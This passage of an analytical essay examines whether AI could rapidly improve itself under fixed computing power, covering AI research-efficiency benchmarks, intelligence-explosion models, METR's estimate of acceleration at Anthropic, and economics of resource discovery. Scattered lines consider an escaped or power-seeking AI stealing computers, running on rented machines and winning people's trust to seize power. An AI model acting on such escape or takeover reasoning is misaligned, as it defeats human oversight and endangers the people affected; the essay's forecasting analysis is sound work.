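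The relevant number depends on what the rivals are competing on. If they are racing to a known target, such as a model good enough to sell, Opus 5.5 gets there in less than half the time on the same chip. If both have 40 hours and the better result wins, it leads by 14 per cent of the distance between a poor solution and the expert's. Someone who hears only "2.3 times, doubling every three months" could easily but wrongly assume that results improve at that rate.

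### What the 2.3 includes

TasteVal fixes the compute for experiments but not for thinking, so a model may produce any number of tokens within the 120 hours. The amount of thinking makes a considerable difference. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at a medium one and 1.29 at the highest. It reached 2.11 with a set-up that kept it thinking while experiments ran. Thinking compute is a resource under this report's definitions, so a multiplier of 2.3 partly reflects one kind of compute replacing another. That substitution is more useful to an agent with many chips than to one that has to use the same few for both thinking and experiments.

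Predicting an experiment's result can make running it unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts, along with the results that preceded each one, and asked them to predict the score. The models' error has been falling since 2023 and is now about halfway between the error from simply repeating the last score and the irreducible error. If the trend continued, models would close 90 per cent of the gap between those two errors around October 2030. The study is the closest thing to a measurement of Yudkowsky's claim about inference. Current models can predict a good deal without testing, but they are a long way from making tests unnecessary, even on small projects in a field with an enormous published literature.

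People still did some things better. In the strongest human attempts, they first measured how much the score varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check.

### How far the result carries over

Each attempt used one chip and ran one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means half the time on the same chip, not half as many chips. Time and chips aren't interchangeable, because a longer project allows more rounds of learning from results, whereas a bigger cluster allows only more experiments per round. AI companies run many large experiments in parallel, and Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel compute is probably growing faster, though they haven't measured it.

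The tasks also gave clear feedback, usually in under ten minutes. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts never tried this version. If the drops are real, models lose about half their efficiency when they have to work out for themselves what counts as progress, as researchers usually do.

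Eight tasks is a small sample, especially since a model's multiplier often differs between tasks by a factor of ten or more. Opus 5.5 refused one task, so its result rests on seven. The three-month doubling time is steadier than the individual figures, staying between 2.5 and 3.0 months when Jaffe and Sherburn dropped models or changed the method of calculation. But it covers less than a year of progress, and models got this far mostly by tuning and combining known methods.

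The definition also favours the people, because it compares the best of two or more of them with the average of a model's six attempts. A different group of experts would raise or lower every multiplier. Once a model has beaten the expert's final score, a direct comparison measures only how soon it did so, not how far ahead it finished. To avoid this last problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and the oldest with GPT-4, then convert the results into human units through models that they can compare with both the experts and the reference model. The conversion assumes that the ratio between two researchers is the same at low scores as at high ones, which may not hold if improvements get harder to find as scores rise.

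On this scale, Opus 5.5 is about 85 times as efficient as GPT-4. Luuk's ceiling of nine doesn't rule that out, because that ceiling depends on the values Luuk chose for b. Forecasters of self-improving AI watch the multiplier closely because doubling it is, by definition, as good as doubling the speed of the chips that run the experiments.

### Choosing which problem to work on

Jaffe and Sherburn gave every researcher a problem to solve. Finding a problem worth solving is a different skill, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of it at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was confident that one proposal was at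 least two points better. Other researchers agreed with that judgement 77 per cent of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Almost all the others were too close to 50 to distinguish from guessing, including Opus 5, which did somewhat better than the best human experts on TasteVal. Longer thinking raised Fable 5 from 48 to 60 per cent but didn't reliably help other models. Baig and colleagues found that models sometimes changed their preference when the two proposals swapped places. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

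The gap between 60 and 77 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. With 92 pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time before they discussed the proposals, and the 77 per cent comes from the clearest cases. More importantly, nobody carried out the projects, so a model that judged proposals better than the researchers did would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. TasteVal avoids this problem by scoring what the experiments achieved.

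If models choose problems less well than people do, they could lose much of their advantage in experiments. Suppose 50 per cent of the projects a human team picks are worth doing, but only 30 per cent of those an AI picks are. An AI that is 2.3 times as efficient within each project would then produce worthwhile results only 1.4 times as fast with the same compute. A company can avoid this loss by letting its staff choose the problems, but an AI working against people would have to choose its own.

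## Testing whether self-improvement can run on fixed computing power

Computing power differs from most scarce inputs because AI systems can improve the software that uses it. Better software allows more research on the same chips, and that research can improve the software again. If progress kept accelerating this way while hardware and human staff stayed fixed, the result would be a *software intelligence explosion*. This possibility is the strongest reply to the claim that a shortage of resources would hold a superintelligence back, because it would require no additional hardware or staff.

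### Returns on reinvested thinking

Whether such an explosion happens depends on what Yudkowsky calls *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, the additional thinking ability an AI gains by thinking about how to improve itself. He illustrated the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. If each neutron leads to an average of k new ones, the reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

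The number of neutrons grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of them came out late. If k had been 1.0006 without those late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth therefore depends on both the return from each round and the length of the round. Yudkowsky thought an AI could have short rounds as well as high returns, because it could reinvest its gains without waiting for new chip factories. He contrasted this with a view he roughly attributed to Hanson, in which k stays only slightly above 1 and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of progress in computer science.

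He offered human evolution as one piece of evidence for high returns. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains apparently didn't become exponentially harder to improve. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is also weak evidence about fixed hardware, because brains were getting bigger. The AI in his explosion scenario may also add hardware, by buying or stealing access to far more computers.

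Thorstad objects that nobody has given enough evidence for the growth rates an intelligence explosion needs. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As support, he compared Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement. Accelerating trends often stop. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated human population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

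Thorstad also points out that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept improving its chips at the same rate only by spending far more on research. This is a good reason to demand evidence for an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't rule one out. Falling productivity slows progress only if research effort grows too slowly to make up for it. The chip industry made up for it with money and people, and an AI company might do so by running more AI researchers on the chips it already has. That would require research effort to grow at least as fast as productivity falls, and people can try to estimate both rates.

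### The condition for acceleration

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the condition with a simple model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make the software efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same hardware. The next doubling needs more papers because the easiest ideas are gone. If it needs six, the two researchers take three months. If the doubling after that needs 18, four researchers take four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

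But if the second doubling needs only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If this pattern continues, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The intervals add up to eight months, by which time the software in the model is infinitely efficient. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

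Eth and Davidson summarise this in one number, the *returns to software research*:

r = doublings of software / doublings of cumulative research effort

A doubling of software means any improvement that raises AI's research output as much as running twice as many copies would. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, then

next doubling time / last doubling time = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, meaning each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of research capacity. The table shows how many days each successive doubling takes if the first takes a month.

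| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 | 41 | 55 | 74 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1.07 | 30 | 29 | 28 | 27 | 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 19 | 12 | 7.6 | 4.8 |

At 0.7 there is no explosion, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months. At 1.07 there is one, but the doublings shorten so gradually that they take almost two years to run off to infinity. At 3 they take less than three months. Someone who worries about how long people would have to respond should therefore ask how far r is above 1, and how fast the first doubling is. (Physical limits would eventually lower r and end the acceleration, but nobody knows how far away they are.)

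Past human research gives a rough estimate of r, because the improvement in software and the growth in the number of researchers are both observable. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite a central estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), has a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. According to Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), experts disagree so much because all this work has used flawed data and models.

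Eth and Davidson's model starts when AI can already do every task in AI research. They expect that a company able to train such a system could soon run the equivalent of millions of excellent researchers on its existing hardware, although the first versions might need thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one. Because the model assumes a fixed but huge amount of hardware, a software explosion, if possible, would mostly help a system that a leading company is already running in its data centres, and do little for one that has escaped to a few rented machines.

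Self-improvement on fixed computing power could still stop because the hardware limits how many experiments a company can run at once, and because training each new model may take months. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for both experiments and training, and could keep doing so.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the first obstacle by estimating the elasticity of substitution between researchers and the computing power they use for experiments. If it is above 1, a growing AI workforce can make up for a fixed supply of computing power, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, the fixed supply caps research effort. An explosion would then require software improvements to become so much easier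 to find as software improves that even a fixed human staff would eventually cause one. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

They looked at how AI companies responded as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with computing should react by using far more computing per employee. Their first specification is

ln(research computing per employee) = constant + s × ln(wage / price of computing)

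where the slope s is the elasticity. They fitted it to 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024 from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and allowed for fixed differences between the companies. The estimate is 2.58. At that value, if wages doubled relative to the price of computing, a company would use about six times as much computing per employee. Researchers and computing look like strong substitutes.

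The second specification assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Since those models keep growing, each such experiment needs more computing every year. Whitfill and Wu replaced the amount of computing with the number of such experiments it could run, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

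An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of computing falls to a tenth, and a company responds by using 100 times as much research computing per employee. A tenfold change in relative price has produced a hundredfold change in quantity, so the elasticity is 2. But suppose the company's largest model also needs 100 times as much computing as before. The company can still run only as many frontier-sized experiments per employee as before, and each costs ten times as much. It hasn't replaced any of them with people, so the elasticity is zero.

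One argument for the second specification is that adding the size of the largest models to the regression completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if the raw amount of computing were what mattered.

The data are weak, though. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing. A news report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run constant, which makes it hard to get any result except complements from the second specification. They acknowledge that their estimate of research computing could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

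The first estimate, 2.58, also depends on how computing prices are calculated. It stays well above 1 when Whitfill and Wu leave out 2024 or use only DeepMind's data, but a different price calculation lowers it to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the drop matters because an estimate below 1 implies a ceiling, although at 0.89 that ceiling would be very high.

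The second specification also weakens Eth and Davidson's answer about experiments needing less computing power. Suppose a better algorithm makes training twice as efficient, and the company uses the gain to train a more capable model on the same chips. An experiment at the new model's scale then takes as many chip-hours as one at the old model's scale did before, so the company can't run any more of them. It can avoid this limit only if small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones.

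Whitfill and Wu assume that small experiments stay equally informative, so AI is no better than people at extrapolating from them. The compute multiplier in TasteVal grew rapidly, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption, because a multiplier that kept growing would work like a growing supply of experiments. But TasteVal's projects are small and quick, so they don't show how well a model can predict the outcome of a training run thousands of times larger.

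### Two conditions that must both hold

The usual models also assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much research a unit of computing power yields on those tasks.

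Each puts its own limit on research:

research ≤ L + X

research ≤ L / (1 − m)^(1/(1 − s))

L is the labour of the human staff, X is the labour that AI supplies on the available chips, m is the share of tasks AI can do, and s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited efficiency multiplies research by at most 5.9, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, that limit rises to about 370. But if the company's chips supply only as much labour as its staff, research can at most double, because total labour only doubles. Teaching AI new tasks without making it more efficient spreads the same chips over more work.

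An explosion therefore needs two returns to be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research staff

capability returns = (k × software share × growth of time horizon) / ((1 − s) × growth of research staff)

Efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and staff at leading companies by a factor of about 2.4. In natural logarithms, these annual growth rates are about 0.92 and 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

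Capability is harder to measure, because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93, and better software accounts for an estimated 46 per cent of that. The remaining term, k, describes how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. At Tadepalli's value of 1.31, every doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Together these figures give capability returns of 3.45.

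Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with the inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

In another 37 per cent of simulations, only the capability condition holds, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is only the share of simulations that produce an explosion when the inputs span the published evidence, not the probability of one. Not every explosion would be fast. With efficiency returns of 1.07, progress would speed up about as gradually as in the corresponding row of the earlier table.

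The capability estimate is less secure than it looks because k comes from only 15 tasks, each of which took people more than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers k from 1.31 to 0.52, which would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4.

The efficiency estimate is more sensitive still. It combines four measurements of how fast efficiency grows, with half the weight on the first:

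| What the measurement covers | Growth rate | Efficiency returns if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to run open models at a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train language models to a fixed standard | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train image recognition to a fixed standard | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

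The last row matters more than its small weight suggests. It comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6. If hardware stopped growing, scale-dependent improvements would presumably come more slowly. Using 0.09 alone would be too pessimistic, since a company could keep looking for methods that suit the very large scale it had already reached. But a growth rate measured while hardware was expanding rapidly is probably too optimistic for a future in which hardware stays fixed.

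The same problem affects the denominator, which is the growth of research input. Tadepalli's central estimate counts only people, although companies were also adding computing power for experiments. Including this computing power raises the growth of research input from 0.86 to about 1.15 and lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80. Tadepalli uses 1.15 only as the upper end of the range.

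More fundamentally, the model includes only the computing power used to run trained AI systems, and leaves out what is needed to train new ones and run experiments. It can be used to work out when AI labour could replace human labour fast enough to sustain an explosion, but a company could meet both conditions and still stall because it had too few chips to test its ideas.

The model may be too cautious in another respect. It would treat an AI that chose research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, so it can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. It also assumes that AI never takes over every task, though some forecasters expect this to happen within a few years.

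### Why code has grown faster than progress

In a 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The company also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic made this estimate by dividing the work into 378 categories, weighting them by staff time and having its own models rate how far AI had automated each.

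Model improvement has sped up much less. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the measurement behind this estimate. On an index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

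A 45-fold increase in code is compatible with a doubling of progress, because code is only one input to research. An engineer can now produce scripts for 45 times as many experiments, but the company can't run that many on the same chips. In the production function with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, multiplying one input by 45 multiplies output by 1.96. This result is close to METR's figure only by coincidence, since the weights are invented.

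Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful programming. When code takes almost no effort to write, engineers ask for tools and tests they would once have skipped, which are usually worth less than the code they would have written anyway. Someone may still have to check it all. In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compared several estimates of how much AI speeds up coding itself. METR had measured a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but considered this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in its study. Even Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, gave an average estimate of 4 times, far below 45.

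### From one company's speedup to a forecast

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that progress at the company is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on things other than their work.

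The estimate changed their forecasts sharply. They define a *superhuman AI researcher* as, roughly, a system so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50 per cent chance that such a system would exist before 2029. By November all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks.

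Their methods give different dates. Extrapolating staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work points to mid-2028, and extrapolating Anthropic's automation ratings points to late 2027. Their main model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup. They had to discard nearly all the simulations, because before METR's report even the most aggressive version of the model put the chance of such a large speedup by November at less than 4 per cent. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion.

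The group has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, partly because the group expected AI to help less before then. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Changes this large within a year suggest that the exact dates deserve little weight. The speedup at Anthropic is better evidence than any date calculated from it.

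Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI's research. Cotra also notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Passing the threshold would show that AI can greatly speed up AI research, but not that each speedup produces a larger one.

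*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central conclusions, including that it observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against the view that self-improvement is about to stop. But Anthropic was buying a lot of computing power at the time, so it might not have run short of experiments yet. A company that doubles its speed while adding hardware can still slow down when it stops adding more.

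The acceleration may also be narrower than a single index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on huge numbers of problems because computers can check the answers automatically. Progress may have sped up less in skills where results are hard to check. Seizing power would depend on several of these skills, including negotiation and winning people's trust.

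Randomised trials could test the disputed step more directly than company histories, and Whitfill and Wu hope to run some. For example, a company could give some research teams much more AI labour but no additional chips for experiments, and give other teams both. If the teams without additional chips kept pace through several rounds of improvement, that would be good evidence that AI labour can replace experiments. If they sped up at first and then fell behind, chips would be the more likely limit.

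## Allowing for new uses of the same resources

A company that can't get more chips may still find better uses for the ones it has. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, had found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers. The rule recovers about 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing power, which used to sit idle because machines ran out of memory while they still had free processors, or the reverse.

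The gain can be far larger when someone discovers a valuable use for a material nobody wanted. The checks so far have mostly taken the quantity of resources as given, so they may underestimate an agent that is good at finding such uses.

### Why matter and resources differ

The economist Erich Zimmermann developed this idea in *World Resources and Industries* (1933). He defined a resource as the function a substance performs for somebody, rather than the substance itself. Before there were people, the earth had coal, oil and waterfalls, but in his view it had no resources, because nobody had a purpose for them. "Resources are not, they become," he wrote in the 1951 edition. *Resourceship* (Bradley, 2007) takes this further and treats mining as a kind of manufacturing, in which firms turn useless matter into supplies. Zimmermann himself thought nature sets outer limits, and he worried that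 the United States was using up its oil and gas too quickly.

Uranium gained a major new use without any change in the amount in the ground. The chemist Martin Klaproth identified it in 1789, and for the next century and a half people used it mainly to colour glass and pottery. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split its atoms. Fully splitting a kilogram of uranium-235 releases as much heat as burning nearly 3,000 tonnes of coal.

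In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, one unit of other resources capped output at 2. If a discovery lets the same resources do ten times as much work, that cap rises to 20.

But exploiting a new use can take far more resources than discovering it. Hahn and Strassmann's fission experiments used equipment that fitted on a table. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. More than 80 per cent of the money went on plants to produce the uranium and plutonium.

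### Simon's bet with Ehrlich

The economist Julian Simon made the best-known case for optimism about resources in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which rewards anyone who finds more of it, uses less, recycles it or discovers a substitute. For example, people want copper wire because it carries telephone calls, and glass fibre can carry them too. According to Econlib's summary, Simon concluded that natural resources are more accurately regarded as infinite than finite, and that people with skill and imagination are the scarce resource. He also said that creating new supplies of copper takes time, capital and raw materials.

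In 1980 Simon challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to exhaust the planet's resources, to bet on prices. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two men staked $200 on each. If the metals cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), the prices of tin and tungsten fell by more than 60 per cent and copper by about 24 per cent, while nickel and chromium became slightly cheaper. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

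The $576 payment makes the fall in metal prices look larger than it was. Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* puts the average fall at 36 per cent after inflation. Consumer prices had risen by about 58 per cent, so the original $1,000 was equivalent to about $1,580 in 1990, and $576 is 36 per cent of that.

Ingenuity only partly explains why metal prices fell during Simon and Ehrlich's bet. The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* attributes the fall in copper's price to a new extraction method, as Simon's theory would predict. But tin's price fell sharply after 1985, when an international agreement that had propped it up collapsed.

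Simon was also lucky with the decade. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of the 99 bets and averaged a 12.8 per cent return. He would also have won 59.5 per cent of the 25-year bets. The periods overlap heavily, so the 99 bets provide little more evidence than ten separate decades would. When Our World in Data considered each metal separately, decade by decade, the two men won about equally often.

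The result also depends on which materials one includes. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, found that, after adjusting for inflation, copper and chromium cost more in 2024 than in 1980, but an index of 42 commodity prices was lower. Of the five metals in the wager, only copper and nickel were cheaper in 2024 than in 1900.

Long-run production figures are better evidence for Simon than the bet is. The world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel, and prices have fluctuated without a strong trend. But buying 40 times as much copper at a similar price costs about 40 times as much. Over a century, human ingenuity roughly offset the depletion of the best ores, but people still had to build the mines and smelters. An agent with little money would need a discovery that lowers the cost of what it wants, and would need it in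 much less than a century.

### More ideas than anyone can try

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models how new ideas come from combining old ones. Weitzman compared research to plant breeding, in which breeders cross existing varieties to produce better ones. Thomas Edison similarly tried thousands of materials before finding a filament that worked in his light bulb. Other inventors could then combine the bulb with something else to make a headlight or a desk lamp.

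With n ideas,

number of pairs = n(n − 1)/2

so 100 ideas give 4,950 pairs and 200 give 19,900. Doubling the ideas roughly quadruples the pairs. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example in which 1 per cent of pairs turn out to be useful and each test costs $1 million. In each round, researchers test every pair they haven't tried before and add the useful ones to their stock of ideas.

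| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | Cost of testing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | $5 billion |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | $6 billion |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | $11 billion |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | $28 billion |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | $128 billion |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | $1.6 trillion |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | $153 trillion |

In the first six rounds, ideas are the scarce input, and progress accelerates because each round produces more of them. The seventh would cost more than seven times the entire output of the American economy in 2020, which was $21 trillion. From then on, the number of useful ideas depends on how much researchers can spend:

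useful ideas per year = research spending / cost per useful idea

*Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) explains that the cost per useful idea falls towards a fixed minimum as untested pairs of ideas become plentiful. After that, the stock of ideas can't grow faster than the economy that pays for the research, so growth settles at a steady rate. The paper also finds that an economy can start with too little capital to keep growing, even with a productive stock of ideas.

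### What intelligence can and can't supply

In the example, researchers who choose pairs at random need 100 tests to find one useful idea, at a cost of $100 million. A researcher who could perfectly predict which pairs will work would need only one test, at a cost of $1 million, a hundredfold gain.

Perfect judgement would reduce the cost of the seventh round from $153 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, which the American economy could afford. But that round would add 1.5 million useful ideas, which would form about 1.2 trillion new pairs, 12 billion of them useful. Developing those 12 billion at $1 million each would take about 570 years of American output. Perfect judgement would therefore delay the limit by only one round, although research would still yield 100 times as many useful ideas per dollar.

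A sensible agent would look for the few combinations that mattered most rather than develop all 12 billion, and intelligence could be worth far more than a factor of 100 in that search. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) allows combinations to differ in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, half of all combinations beat a technology of average quality, about one in six beat a technology one standard deviation above average, and about one in 3.5 million beat a technology five above. Improvements become extremely rare as technology advances, but the number of combinations grows so quickly that it can offset this and keep growth steady.

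This works only if researchers can sort through the combinations using almost no resources and build just the promising ones. If every combination takes some resources to examine, progress slows. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), whose model *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* also describes, doubt that AI could remove this limit permanently. Just 266 ideas have about 10^80 possible combinations of any size, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Examining them all is impossible, but a good chess program finds strong moves without examining every possible game. A better reasoner could similarly dismiss most combinations unseen, but only if ideas follow patterns that make this possible.

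The cost of a test also varies enormously. Trying a new combination of software components may take a few seconds of computing, whereas a new alloy for jet engines needs furnaces, test rigs and months of heating and cooling. Intelligence can reduce the number of alloys worth making, but someone still has to make and test the remaining ones. (Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth*, also complains that economists' theories of growth through ideas leave out energy.)

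### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Although combinations multiply so fast, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research is getting harder. They measured research productivity by dividing productivity growth by research effort. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, American research effort rose 23-fold, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. At the average rate of decline, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same pace. According to Not Boring's *What Do You Do With an Idea?*, they found the same pattern in all the cases they examined, which included computer chips, crop yields and medicine.

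The finding is compatible with Weitzman's model. Suppose 100 researchers add ten ideas a year to a stock of 100, so that it initially grows by 10 per cent a year. When the stock reaches 1,000, they still add ten ideas a year, but it grows by only 1 per cent. Research productivity in Bloom's sense has fallen by nine-tenths, although each idea took no more work to find.

The fall in research productivity matters a lot to an agent trying to make progress quickly. Amodei expects powerful AI to make at least 50 years of biological progress in five. If research productivity in biology fell at the average American rate, going ten times as fast would take ten times today's research effort at the start. By the end, productivity would have halved almost four times, so the same pace would take about 144 times today's effort. Millions of AI researchers could easily supply that much thinking. But Bloom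 and colleagues measure effort mainly by spending, which also pays for laboratories, and copying an AI doesn't provide more of those.

Other economists question whether ideas are the problem. Teresa Fort and colleagues tracked patents at American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen. The relationship between patents and firms' growth had stayed fairly stable, but growth unrelated to patents had fallen. As EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains, more and better researchers are just what the economy needs if Bloom and colleagues are right, but if Fort and colleagues are right, part of the obstacle lies elsewhere, and a superintelligence that only invented things wouldn't remove it. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, though, since firms can learn to file more of them without discovering more.

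### Uses that nobody has listed

Weitzman's researchers know which pairs they could try. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that no such list exists for the uses of real objects. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Its uses are indefinite in number and have no natural order, and nobody can deduce one from another. They also depend on who is holding the screwdriver and what that person wants.

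They then argue that algorithms can't find truly new uses, because a program works within a space of possibilities that its designers have defined, and a new use lies outside that space. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts with only an engine block. A person would see that the block's hard corner could crack the shells. In their view, the robot could work this out only if somebody had already given it the relevant properties and the ways to combine them. They conclude that AI of the present kind can't become generally intelligent in the way organisms are.

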